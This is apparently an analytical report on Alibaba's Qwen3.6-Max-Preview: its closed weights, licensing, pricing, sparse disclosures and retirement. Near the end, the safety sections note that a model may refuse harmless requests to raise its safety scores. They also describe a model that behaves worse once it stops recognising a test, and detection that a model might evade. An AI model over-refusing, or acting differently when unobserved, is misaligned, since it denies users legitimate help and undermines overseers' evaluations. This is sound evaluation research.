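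Length alone could also cause a decline in long sessions. Al-Negheimish and colleagues found that four open models, including Qwen3.6-27B, did worse on longer texts even with the simplest questions, which required only finding a stated fact. The models averaged 99% when the text was about 130 tokens long and 86% when it was about 2,600. An agent's record of a programming job is often far longer than these texts.

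The account also fits Artificial Analysis's results, in which Max-Preview beat Plus at writing scientific functions but not at long terminal tasks. Those results compare two Qwen models, not Qwen with Claude, so they make the commenter's impression more plausible but don't confirm it.

Both of these commenters referred only to "Qwen" and posted within three hours of the thread's start, on the day Alibaba announced Max-Preview. That was too little time to form a habit of preferring the new model, so their experience must have come mostly, and perhaps entirely, from earlier Qwen models.

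The third account is more likely to be about Max-Preview itself, and it is negative. The commenter gave the model a hard problem and reported that it thought for about 15 seconds, where ChatGPT 5.4 Pro would have taken 15 minutes, and that its answer was much worse. At the speed listed by Design for Online, 15 seconds allows only about 500 tokens of reasoning. Qwen's high token totals on Artificial Analysis's tests don't guarantee that the model will think for long about a particular problem that needs it. The comment doesn't include the problem or the settings, so others can't check whether more reasoning would have helped.

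User reports like these are most useful for finding things to test. A benchmark usually records whether the final result passed, while a user also notices that the model stopped thinking too early, or that its advice was correct but took an hour to apply. These reports are a poor way to rank models, because people post about striking successes and failures, use different settings and know which model they are judging.

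Chance can mislead even a careful user. If one model answers 80% of a programmer's questions correctly and another answers 70%, the weaker model will still get more right about a fifth of the time when each is asked ten questions. The path-tracing programmer could have learned more by saving 50 old questions with known answers, giving them to each model several times and grading the replies without knowing which model wrote them.

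## The closed weights: earlier and later Qwen flagships, and Alibaba's reasons

Alibaba had already launched Qwen flagships with closed weights in January 2025, September 2025 and January 2026. Some accounts of the April 2026 launch wrongly describe Qwen3.6-Max-Preview as the first. Doolpa's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.6-Max-Preview* (2026) says the weights were closed "for the first time in the Qwen series' history", and the marketing firm Digital Applied makes a similar claim.

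Between those launches, though, Alibaba published the weights of two other models that it also presented as its best.

### Flagships before April 2026

Alibaba released Qwen2.5-Max on January 28, 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Alibaba unveils Qwen 2.5-Max AI model, saying it outperforms DeepSeek-V3* (2025). About a week later, in a press release about the model's seventh place on Chatbot Arena, Alibaba (2025) called it "proprietary" and directed developers to Model Studio.

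Alibaba sold a closed, hosted model called simply Qwen-Max in 2024, before Qwen2.5-Max. *More, Better Open Source Options*, an article by DeepLearning.AI, also lists Qwen Plus and Qwen Turbo as API variants alongside the downloadable Qwen2.5 models.

Soon after releasing Qwen2.5-Max, Alibaba promised to publish the model's weights. Qwen's post introducing QwQ-Max-Preview, a reasoning model built on Qwen2.5-Max, describes an open release of both QwQ-Max and Qwen2.5-Max under the Apache 2.0 licence as "planned soon".

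QwQ-Max-Preview wrote the post, and Alibaba left the model's reasoning in the published text. The reasoning refers to a request to announce the open release of QwQ-Max and smaller models such as QwQ-32B. It mentions no such request for Qwen2.5-Max, so the model may have added that part of the promise itself, though Alibaba still published it.

The company later released QwQ-32B, but neither of the two large models. In August 2026, Qwen wrote in the model card for Qwen3.8 that it was bringing "a Qwen-Max-class model to open release" for the first time. Qwen advertises its open models and is unlikely to have overlooked one, so this is good evidence that every earlier Max model stayed closed.

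When Alibaba's Qwen team announced the Qwen3 generation on April 29, 2025, it called an open model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, "our flagship model." Alibaba put an updated version on Hugging Face in July, as VentureBeat's *Alibaba's new open source Qwen3-235B-A22B-2507 beats Kimi-2 and offers low compute version* (2025) reported.

Qwen3-Max followed in September with a trillion parameters and closed weights. According to one version of the April claim, it had open weights under a commercial licence, but *Qwen3 Goes Big (and Smaller)* states that its weights were unavailable, "like Alibaba's other Max models". The article also reports that Qwen3-Max scored just below the smaller, open Qwen3-235B-A22B on Artificial Analysis's index. People who judged by that index in autumn 2025 could therefore reasonably think that Alibaba's best model was open.

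In January 2026, Qwen3-Max-Thinking scored 40, while the reasoning version of the open model scored 29. Artificial Analysis called Qwen3-Max-Thinking Alibaba's "flagship proprietary reasoning model".

Alibaba returned to open weights with its next flagship, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B. It published the weights on February 16, according to Qwen's dated list on the code-sharing site GitHub. The Qwen3.5 generation also had a closed Max model, Qwen3.5-Max-Preview, which does not appear on that list.

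| Date | Leading model | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| January 28, 2025 | Qwen2.5-Max | Closed, despite a promise to open them |
| Early 2025 | QwQ-Max-Preview | Closed, despite a promise to open QwQ-Max |
| April 29, 2025 | Qwen3-235B-A22B | Open |
| September 2025 | Qwen3-Max | Closed |
| January 2026 | Qwen3-Max-Thinking | Closed |
| February 16, 2026 | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | Open |
| April 2, 2026 | Qwen3.6-Plus | Closed |
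| April 20, 2026 | Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | Closed |
| May 20, 2026 | Qwen3.7-Max | Closed |
| August 2, 2026 | Qwen3.8-Max | Open from August 12, without all the hosted features |
| November 16, 2026 | Qwen4-Max | Closed |

Other accounts date Alibaba's turn toward closed weights differently. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* says that top Qwen models had been closed "since late 2025", which overlooks both Qwen2.5-Max and the open flagship of February 2026. DataNorth's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.6-Plus* calls Plus the company's third closed model and a sign of a strategic shift. That count is too low, since Qwen2.5-Max, Qwen3-Max and Qwen3-Max-Thinking were already closed. Even by DataNorth's count, Max-Preview was not Alibaba's first closed model.

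### What did change in April

Still, Alibaba did not publish the weights of any large Qwen3.6 model. In the previous three generations, customers could not download the Max model but could download a fairly large related model. The next table covers only general-purpose models, not those built for programming or other special tasks.

| Generation | Max model | Largest open model, in parameters |
|---|---|---|
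| Qwen2.5 | Closed | 72 billion |
| Qwen3 | Closed | 235 billion |
| Qwen3.5 | Closed | 397 billion |
| Qwen3.6 | Closed | 35 billion |
| Qwen3.7 | Closed | None on Alibaba's list |
| Qwen3.8 | Open | 2.4 trillion |

The largest open Qwen3.6 model was less than a tenth of the size of its Qwen3.5 counterpart. Alibaba also published fewer sizes. It lists eight Qwen3.5 models, ranging from 0.8 billion to 397 billion parameters, and two Qwen3.6 models.

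Programmers with one good graphics card gained from the change, since Qwen3.6-27B beat the 397-billion-parameter model in Alibaba's own coding tests. The customers who lost out were mostly companies and cloud hosts with enough hardware to run a much larger model. They had to wait until August for a new one from Alibaba.

### Qwen3.7-Max and a gap in open releases

Alibaba launched Qwen3.7-Max on May 20, a month after Max-Preview, at a company conference in Hangzhou. The same day, Alibaba Cloud introduced a new AI chip, the Zhenwu M890, and a server that holds 128 AI chips. It offered the server through the same platform where it sold its models, so the closed flagship was part of a larger set of computing services for rent.

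The company used one demonstration to promote both the model and the chip. Qwen3.7-Max worked for 35 hours, without human help, on a piece of low-level code for a chip that had not appeared in its training. T-Head, an Alibaba subsidiary, makes the chip. Alibaba Cloud says the finished code ran ten times as fast as T-Head's official version. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* points out that the test was internal. The speedup would also be less impressive if the official version was poorly optimized.

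Alibaba's list contains no open Qwen3.7 models. After Qwen3.6-27B on April 22, the next entry is from August 12, 16 weeks later. By this measure, the company was more closed after May than in April, when it released two smaller models within a few days of Max-Preview.

### The Qwen3.8-Max weights and their licence

TechNode's *Alibaba outlines Qwen3.8 with 2.4 trillion parameters* (2026) reported that Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8 in July and said it would publish the weights soon. Alibaba first offered Qwen3.8-Max-Preview as a hosted model. Chinese accounts date the full launch to August 2. On August 3, SiliconANGLE's *Alibaba debuts Qwen3.8-Max model with 2.4T parameters* (2026) reported that the weights would follow the next week.

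This time Alibaba kept its promise and published the weights, on August 12, as Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. It confirmed the release in its quarterly results on August 20. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* says the weights came out within a week of the launch, but Alibaba's list dates their release to ten days after it.

The downloadable model differs somewhat from the hosted Qwen3.8-Max that Alibaba sells. Qwen explains in the model card that the download accepts only text and always reasons before it answers, while the hosted model can also process images and reply without reasoning. The hosted model's context window is one million tokens by default. The download's is about 262,000, which users can extend to about a million.

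Few organisations can run it in any case. The model takes up 4.8 terabytes at two bytes per weight, the precision of the full Qwen3.6-27B download. Alibaba's M890 chip has 144 gigabytes of memory, so it would take at least 34 of them just to hold the weights. Compressing each weight to half a byte would cut that to nine, but would reduce quality somewhat.

Alibaba published the weights under its own licence, so its earlier statement that all its open-weight models were under Apache 2.0 does not apply to this one. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* describes the terms as similar to the permissive MIT licence, with extra conditions for large users. A product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must credit the model. A business that sells access to the model, or a coding assistant built on it, needs a separate licence once annual revenue passes $50 million.

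eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits* (2026) adds that companies can use the model internally without a separate licence, whatever their revenue. A bank that earns billions could run it for its own staff, while a much smaller cloud company that rented it to others might have to negotiate with Alibaba.

The two accounts differ on whose revenue counts. eWeek refers to the revenue of the whole business, while DeepLearning.AI seems to mean that of the service built on the model. The difference matters most to large cloud companies. Under eWeek's reading, such a company would need a licence to host Qwen3.8-Max for even its first paying customer, whereas under DeepLearning.AI's it could first build the service up to $50 million in revenue.

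According to Forkast, Alibaba wanted a share of revenue from major commercial users. Forkast treats this as a break with a policy of free self-hosting and cites Moonshot AI as the precedent. Moonshot's Kimi K3 requires a commercial agreement from companies with more than $20 million in annual sales. But *More, Better Open Source Options* reports that two of the downloadable Qwen2.5 models, including the largest, already required special arrangements for commercial use.

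Qwen3.8-Max still counts as an open-weight model, though the licence limits who can make a large business out of it.

### Qwen4-Max

Alibaba returned to closed weights with its next flagship, Qwen4-Max. It launched the model on November 16 without publishing the weights but said it would soon release smaller models from the series, according to *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026), a Bloomberg report in Deccan Chronicle. A Korean summary of the launch, *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), notes that Alibaba's announcement does not mention opening the weights of the Max model.

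Size can't explain why Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max's weights closed, because the model has 2.4 trillion parameters, the same as the one Alibaba had published in August. It also wasn't so far ahead of its rivals that Alibaba had a unique technology to protect. According to the Korean summary, it ranked first on only four of the 16 benchmarks that Alibaba reported.

The summary of *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) later repeated the April mistake in a new form, contrasting the new model with "earlier Qwen flagships", whose weights were supposedly open. That is true of Qwen3.8-Max, Qwen4-Max's immediate predecessor, but Alibaba opened the weights of only three of the ten earlier models in the table of flagships.

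Stan lists Qwen4-Max at $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens. The next table shows what the earlier 20-call agent session would cost at each flagship's prices, assuming no caching and the same number of tokens for every model.

| Model | Weights | Input / output price | 20-call session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | Closed | $1.30 / $7.80 | $1.87 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | Closed | $2.50 / $7.50 | $3.30 |
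| Qwen3.8-Max | Open | $2.00 / $6.00 | $2.64 |
| Qwen4-Max | Closed | $1.50 / $4.50 | $1.98 |

*Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* predicted that open weights would lower prices, because other hosts could offer the same model. Alibaba did lower its price when it opened a flagship's weights, but it lowered the price by another quarter when it kept the next flagship closed. Competition from other companies' models may have mattered more than competition from other hosts of Alibaba's own. Four prices are too few to settle the question, and the models use different numbers of tokens for the same job.

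### What Alibaba said

Alibaba Cloud gave no reason for keeping the weights closed in its launch post for Qwen3.6-Max-Preview. The model's preview status does not explain the decision either, because Alibaba was already describing the coming model as proprietary. Alibaba also held back the weights of Qwen3.8-Max-Preview while that model was unfinished, but it said from the start that they would follow.

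Alibaba's executives spoke more openly about money. On March 19, a month before the launch, the company reported that its cloud revenue in the last quarter of 2025 had grown 36% in a year, to 43.3 billion yuan (Alibaba, 2026). Eddie Wu, the chief executive, called its model-as-a-service platform, which sells access to hosted models, a "new engine driving cloud business growth".

Wu explained the hope behind this on that day's earnings call (AllMind, *Q3 2026 Alibaba Group Holding Ltd Earnings Call*). Companies had typically spent only about 5% of their revenue on cloud services and software. If AI agents took over ordinary office work, Wu argued, Alibaba's potential market would grow several times larger. For example, a company that now pays people to check invoices might pay for tokens instead.

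In the same results, Alibaba also promoted Qwen as the world's most widely used open-source model family. Toby Xu, the finance chief, made a similar point on the call and said Alibaba would keep investing heavily in Qwen, according to MarketBeat. The executives presented open models and hosted models as strengths of the same business. In these remarks, neither Wu nor Xu said Alibaba had to close its flagship to earn money from it.

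Alibaba's financial results even use the word "proprietary" in connection with Qwen3.5, whose largest model the company had released with open weights a month earlier. In financial documents, the word can simply mean that the company developed the technology itself. The launch post for Max-Preview is clearer because it calls the model both hosted and proprietary.

In May, Wu told investors that the company expected its model and application services to pass 10 billion yuan in annual recurring revenue during the June quarter and reach 30 billion by the end of the year, according to Alibaba Cloud. Annual recurring revenue is the current rate of repeat sales, scaled up to a full year. Ten billion yuan is about $1.4 billion, which is what customers would pay in a year for two million of the 20-call sessions a day at Max-Preview's Singapore price.

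These services still brought in only about a fifth of Alibaba's AI revenue. Their annual rate of 10 billion yuan works out to 2.5 billion a quarter, while the company reported 12.4 billion yuan of revenue from AI-related products in the June quarter. But Wu was predicting that revenue from the services would triple in about half a year, so Alibaba had a strong interest in getting customers to use models through its own platform.

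### What Qwen cost Alibaba

Alibaba launched both Max-Preview and Qwen3.7-Max in the June quarter of 2026. It had just created a division for its AI laboratories, the Qwen consumer app and the office-work agent QwenWork. The division lost 13.9 billion yuan that quarter on revenue of 3.3 billion, compared with a loss of 3.2 billion for the same businesses a year earlier (Alibaba, 2026). The losses are adjusted EBITA, a measure of operating profit that leaves out some costs, such as shares given to staff.

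That loss includes the consumer app, which Alibaba was promoting heavily, so it doesn't show what Qwen models cost to train. The division also probably pays to develop the models without receiving most of the income from them, because developers pay for them through Alibaba Cloud. The cloud division earned 5.6 billion yuan, so the two divisions together lost about 8.2 billion, compared with 0.8 billion a year before.

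Alibaba could afford this, since its e-commerce business earned 39.7 billion yuan in the same quarter. But its capital expenditure rose by 75% to 67.7 billion yuan, and after that spending, 44.7 billion yuan more in cash went out than came in. This gave its managers good reason to look for more paying customers.

These losses alone don't explain Alibaba's decision in April to keep the weights of Qwen3.6-Max-Preview closed. Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max eight days before it reported the losses, when its managers must have had a good idea of how the quarter had gone. Pressure to earn money from AI is consistent with both a closed model and an open one with a commercial licence.

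### What commentators inferred

Most explanations of the April decision come from outside the company. DataNorth described the closed Qwen3.6-Plus as part of a move to make money through Alibaba's cloud platform. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* drew the same conclusion from Alibaba's decisions to close its top models and start charging for its coding program, Qwen Code, and from changes in the Qwen team's leadership.

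Charging for Qwen Code fits the revenue explanation well. The program is open source, so users were presumably paying for the hosted model it runs on. Each use of a free tier costs the company money, so ending it would have saved money whether or not the flagship was open.

The two decisions reinforce each other. A programmer who loses free access to an open model can look for a cheaper host, but only Alibaba and its resellers could supply Max-Preview. Programmers could still use Qwen for free by running Qwen3.6-27B on their own computers and connecting it to a coding program.

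The change of leadership is a weaker explanation. Alibaba put its AI work into a new group under Wu in March, but it had already kept Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max closed before then, and it opened Qwen3.8-Max five months after the reorganisation. The change could at most explain why Alibaba did not open a large Qwen3.6 model. New management might well care more about revenue and less about reputation among researchers, and Alibaba published a very large model in February but only small ones in April. Alibaba has not given the reorganisation as a reason in its launch post or its results.

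The simplest explanation for Max-Preview's closed weights is that Alibaba had never published the weights of a Max model. It is harder to explain why Alibaba didn't publish a larger Qwen3.6 model alongside it, as it had in previous generations.

The Qwen3.8-Max licence is better evidence of Alibaba's motives than the company's silence in April. It lets even very large companies use the model internally for free, but requires large hosts and sellers of coding assistants to reach an agreement with Alibaba. These businesses compete most directly with Model Studio and Alibaba's own coding products. So at least by August, Alibaba was much more worried about others selling its best model than about others using it.

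eWeek sees the open models as a way of attracting future customers. In its account, developers start with the free 27B model, build products on it, and have to pay when they grow and need the Max model. The first part is plausible, but eWeek goes too far in claiming that every truly successful company would eventually pay. By its own description of the licence, a manufacturer or a hospital could use the Max model internally at any size and owe nothing.

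### The case for closing the weights

Training a large model costs a lot of money upfront. Once the weights are public, other hosts can sell access to the same model without having paid to train it.

Suppose a company spends $100 million on training a model, and a 20-call session costs $1.00 to run. If the company is the only seller and charges $1.87, it makes $0.87 per session and recovers the training cost after about 115 million sessions. If it publishes the weights and a host with the same running costs charges $1.10, the company needs a billion sessions to recover the training cost at that price. The cost figures are invented, but they show how a fairly small price cut can make training much harder to pay for.

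This argument depends on customers having no equally good alternative. In April 2026 they had one in Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6, which had comparable scores and a lower price. Keeping Max-Preview's weights closed stopped other hosts from undercutting Alibaba with Max-Preview, but they could still do so with Kimi K2.6. Closed weights would have protected Alibaba more if Max-Preview had been clearly better than every open model.

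Alibaba may also have lower running costs than other hosts, because it designs its own chips and serves many customers at once. If so, it could compete on price even if it released the weights, and might gain more from the extra users than it lost to rival hosts. Alibaba has not published the figures needed to check this.

### The case against, and the small models

The main argument against closing the weights is that Qwen became popular through its open models. Alibaba said other developers had made more than 180,000 models from them by the end of October 2025, and more than 200,000 by April 2026. eWeek reported more than 300,000 in August. Those developers learned to use Qwen models, and some will have recommended them to an employer or paid for a hosted version.

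When Alibaba held back its best models, other laboratories took the lead in open weights. Moonshot and Z.ai traded first place, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*. Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max days after Moonshot made Kimi K3 available. The article describes the August release as Alibaba's answer to Moonshot, a reasonable inference from the timing.

Open weights also matter to customers who can't send their data to Alibaba. With an open-weight model, a law firm could run the model itself or choose a host in its own country that keeps no copy of its documents. To use Max-Preview, the firm had to accept the terms of Alibaba or a reseller, and a reseller still passed the text on to Alibaba.

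The usual reply is that the smaller models stayed open, and that these are the ones most people can use. Some evidence supports this. The number of derived models kept growing between April and August, while every Qwen flagship was closed. Hugging Face recorded only 978 downloads of Qwen3.8-Max in one month, although that count may date from soon after its release. The model needs at least nine of Alibaba's largest chips, so it will never add much to the total of three billion downloads.

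However, growth in derived models lags behind changes in reputation. Someone who adapted a Qwen model in June probably used weights that Alibaba had published in April or earlier. If developers had begun to move to Kimi or GLM that summer, these totals might not have shown it yet. The counts also come from different sources and may not cover the same websites.

The reply fits Qwen3.6 well, because Alibaba released a strong open model with 27 billion parameters two days after the closed flagship. It does not fit Qwen3.7, which has no open version on Alibaba's list. Alibaba has promised smaller open Qwen4 models but did not release them with Qwen4-Max.

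## What Alibaba disclosed, and the model's retirement

Alibaba published very little about how it built Qwen3.6-Max-Preview. In the launch post, Alibaba Cloud explained how to call the model and how far it had improved on Qwen3.6-Plus, and invited feedback. The post ends with a citation for researchers, which refers to the post itself rather than to a technical report.

The table combines the post with Alibaba's release logs and customer guide.

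| Subject | What Alibaba published |
|---|---|
| Access | Hosted only, on Qwen Studio and Model Studio |
| Input and output | Text, with limits on length |
| Performance | Benchmark scores and gains over Plus |
| Size | "Largest in the Qwen3.6 series", with no number |
| Architecture | Nothing |
| Training data | Nothing |
| Training method | Nothing |
| Safety evaluation | Nothing, apart from a general claim of better "knowledge reliability" |

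Alibaba disclosed more about the open models. In Alibaba Cloud's *Model releases and updates*, the entry for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B describes a mixture of experts combined with linear attention, a technique that reduces the computation needed to process long texts. The entry for Max-Preview, four days later, has no such description. Max-Preview may have used the same design, but Alibaba didn't confirm it.

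According to the same entry, only the model's plain-text capabilities were open for experimentation "at present", and the reseller EmpirioLabs noted that multimodal use was "not yet enabled". Max-Preview may therefore have been able to process images even though Alibaba offered only its text capabilities.

### The parameter count

DataNorth and Rowe both wrongly reported that Max-Preview had 35 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. Those figures belong to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which Alibaba Cloud describes as a "35B/3B MoE model". Alibaba lists the two models separately in its log and calls Max-Preview the largest of the series, so it must have had more than 35 billion parameters.

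DataNorth also used the wrong figure of 3 billion active parameters to argue that Max-Preview was much more efficient to run than GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.7. The argument depends entirely on that figure. The model's speed of 34 tokens a second would also be surprisingly low with so few active parameters, although speed depends on the hardware and the number of users too.

Resellers give a much larger figure. OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many companies' models, describes the model as a sparse mixture of experts with "approximately 1 trillion total parameters". WaveSpeedAI gives the same figure in almost the same sentence, so the two listings probably share a source, though neither cites one.

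A trillion parameters is plausible, since Qwen3-Max was that size, but someone may have assumed that the new model was the same. Alibaba did change the size of its Max models. Qwen3.8-Max was more than twice as large as Qwen3-Max. At two bytes per weight, a trillion parameters would take up about two terabytes, roughly 36 times the size of the full Qwen3.6-27B download.

Prices can't settle the question either. Qwen4-Max is as large as Qwen3.8-Max, yet Alibaba charged much less per output token for it than for Max-Preview. Hardware, design and profit margin can easily affect price more than size does.

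Artificial Analysis therefore gives the best answer, which is that Alibaba has not disclosed the model's size. According to *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*, Alibaba also withheld the parameter count, architecture and training details of the model's successor, so it did not withhold the size just because Max-Preview was a trial release.

### Safety information

Some developers release a new model with a system card, which reports how they tested it for dangerous abilities and unwanted behaviour. Alibaba does not appear to have published one for Max-Preview. Outside researchers and government bodies do not appear to have published any safety tests that name the model either. Alibaba may have tested it privately without releasing the results.

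Government testers did examine other Chinese models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, the month Alibaba launched Max-Preview. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) described GLM-5.2 as probably the most capable open-weight model at the time of its release, and its performance on safeguards and security as "mixed".

Both of those models have open weights, so a government laboratory can run them on its own computers without sending questions about cyberattacks to a foreign company's servers. That may have influenced CAISI's choice, though CAISI could also have chosen the models for their popularity or ability.

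In July 2025, nine months before Max-Preview was released, the Chinese research institute CAICT tested 15 models from three companies, including nine Qwen models. It rated nine of the 15 as medium risk, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. The newsletter adds that CAICT has anonymised most of the safety test results it has reported, so they would be of limited use to someone choosing a particular model.

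*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a much larger academic study, also appears to omit Max-Preview. It collected answers from 192 models, including Qwen3.6-Plus, Flash, 27B and 35B-A3B, on eight safety benchmarks. Two of its four authors work at the UK AI Security Institute.

Neither closed weights nor cost was the obstacle. The team sent its questions through an ordinary API. The eight benchmarks have 5,255 questions, and the team allowed at most 1,024 output tokens for each. At Max-Preview's Singapore price, the output would have cost at most about $42, plus a little for input and the cost of grading. Longer reasoning would have raised the bill, but hardly beyond what a university could afford.

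Even a full set of results would have needed careful reading. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that models that refused harmful requests more often also tended to refuse more of the harmless requests that only sounded dangerous. A company could raise its model's score on some safety tests by making it refuse almost everything, including a question from a nurse who needs to know what dose is lethal in order to avoid it.

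The closest thing to a safety result for Max-Preview is its score on the ethics and safety criteria in the Chinese legal benchmark. That score does not show whether the model would help someone write malware.

### What outsiders could study

While the API was open, researchers could send Max-Preview any text, grade its answers and read the reasoning it displayed. They could also test whether that reasoning left out something that influenced an answer. For example, a tester could ask the same medical question twice, adding to one version a remark that a famous doctor favours answer B. If the model switched to B and its displayed reasoning didn't mention the doctor, that reasoning would be incomplete.

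Researchers could also check whether Alibaba had changed the model, which its undated name would not show. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe a method that needs only questions and answers. They estimate each question's difficulty, *b*, and how sharply it separates models, *a*. A model's ability, *θ*, is here its tendency to give the answer the test counts as safe. The probability that it gives that answer is 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))). If *a* is 2, a model gives the safe answer about 73% of the time when *θ* is half a point above *b*, and about 27% when *θ* is half a point below.

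A tester can estimate a model's *θ* from 40 questions and repeat the test a few months later. A large shift suggests that the model has changed. The team compared 8,911 pairs of models, and 40 questions were enough to tell the two models apart on at least one benchmark in 99.5% of pairs.

Two models can have the same *θ* but get different questions right, so the team also compared individual answers. It retested 16 hosted services on 500 questions each and identified 13 of the 14 distinct models behind them. Someone who had saved Max-Preview's answers in April could have used this method in July to check for an unannounced update.

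The method detects a change in behaviour but doesn't identify the cause, which could be new weights, a different system prompt or merely different server software. The team didn't test it on a model trained to evade detection. It also requires saved answers from the earlier date, which nobody can collect later.

Other research requires the weights. With an open model, a researcher can record the model's internal activity as it reads a request, and train a small program to tell from that activity whether the model treats the request as a test. The researcher can then suppress that signal and see whether the model behaves worse when it no longer recognises the test. Through the API, the researcher sees only what the model writes, and the model may notice a test without mentioning it.

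Retraining is similar. A safety researcher might want to know whether undoing a model's refusals takes 100 examples or 100,000. Anyone with suitable hardware can test this on Qwen3.6-27B, but for Max-Preview, Alibaba would have had to run the experiment or provide access. Results from the smaller model are a reasonable starting point, though the larger one might respond differently.

### The safety case for keeping control

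Closed weights also have a safety advantage, because the developer can correct, monitor or withdraw the model. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the safety of an open model doesn't automatically carry over to modified versions, and that compliance can't be enforced. Its proposed checklist includes new safety tests after further training and a comparison with the original model, but a careless or malicious user can ignore it.

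If someone had discovered a wording that got Max-Preview to explain how to break into a hospital's network, Alibaba could have blocked that wording for every customer at once and searched for accounts that had used it. If the wording also worked on Qwen3.6-27B, Alibaba could publish a corrected version, but the copies already on people's computers would still explain how to do it.

This is a strong argument for keeping control of a model with seriously dangerous abilities, but a weaker defence of saying so little about one. Alibaba could have published safety results for Max-Preview without releasing the weights, or let a few outside researchers study the weights under an agreement. Without such outside scrutiny or published results, customers had to trust that the company was watching for misuse and fixing problems. Control also lets a company change a model without notice, and a correction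 that protects the public can spoil a researcher's unfinished experiment.

It is also doubtful that Alibaba's control of this one model provided much protection. Once the company had published the weights of the more capable Qwen3.8-Max, anyone with enough hardware could run that model instead, without Alibaba's supervision.

### The end of service

Alibaba's power to withdraw the model soon mattered in practice. Alibaba Cloud's *Model decommissioning policy* distinguishes stable models from preview models, and it counts any model with "preview" in its name as a preview model.

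| After Alibaba announces the retirement | Stable model | Preview model |
|---|---|---|
| New users lose access | At once | At once |
| Limits on existing users' requests may tighten | From the same day | From the same day |
| New purchases end | After 30 days | Not applicable |
| All service ends | After 3 months | After 14 days |

These are minimum periods, and Alibaba can postpone or cancel a retirement. It also promises to message anyone who used the model in the previous three months. An older version of the rules, Alibaba Cloud's *Model deprecation* (2025), gave 30 days' notice for dated versions and three months for stable models.

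Two weeks is a short time to replace a model in a working product. A company would have to choose a successor, test it, adjust its instructions and fix whatever broke, possibly while its request limits were falling. Alibaba Cloud recommends stable models for working products, so a customer who built a business on Max-Preview took a known risk.

EmpirioLabs gave October 10, 2026 as the retirement date and warned that later requests would fail. OpenRouter gave October 9 and recommended Qwen3.8-Max as the replacement. Time zones probably explain the difference. Alibaba Cloud's *Notice on the Decommissioning of Selected Historical Snapshot Models*, which covers an earlier group of models, sets the cutoff at midnight in Beijing, when it is still the previous day in Europe and America.

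Alibaba's policy page also lists a batch of models retired on October 10, but it links to six notices without naming the models. The matching date makes it very likely that Max-Preview was in that batch.

The service may have lasted longer in some places. According to a later version of the OpenRouter listing, no provider has served the model since November 8, four weeks after the announced date. Alibaba may have postponed the shutdown for some customers or regions, or OpenRouter may have been slow to record it. Artificial Analysis already showed "No publicly available API" in early November. Its pages still have a notice that it benchmarks the model every 18 hours, but this appears to be standard wording for deprecated models, so it doesn't mean that Max-Preview still works.

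Qwen3.6-Max-Preview's retirement date, October 10, is 173 days after its April 20 release. By comparison, Alibaba withdrew qwen-max-2025-01-25, the dated version of Qwen2.5-Max, in May 2026, more than 15 months after its release. Alibaba also removes a model's documentation when it retires the model. A help page whose address still names Qwen3.6-Max now leads to Alibaba Cloud's *Recommended models*, a general list.

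### Repeating the published tests

Nobody outside Alibaba has been able to run new tests on Max-Preview since the shutdown. Alibaba may still have the weights and could publish them or restore the service, but it has announced no plan to do either.

Several questions about the model will therefore probably go unanswered. Researchers can no longer check whether its lead on the hardest Chinese legal questions holds on a fresh set, or run it on the original SWE-bench Pro tasks to see how much Alibaba's corrections affected the score.

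Researchers who saved the model's answers can still regrade them with a better judge, check the original grading for errors, or count how often the model gave a warning. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues published the full responses of the models they tested, so others can do this too. But saved answers cover only the questions people asked before October, and an agent's saved record can't show what it would have done with a different tool or more time.

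A researcher can download the same Qwen3.6-27B weights years from now and run old or new tests on them. The results may still differ slightly because of software, hardware or randomness in how the model generates text, but the researcher can vary these one at a time. While Max-Preview was available, a different score on a repeated test could also have come from an unannounced update, which only Alibaba could have ruled out.
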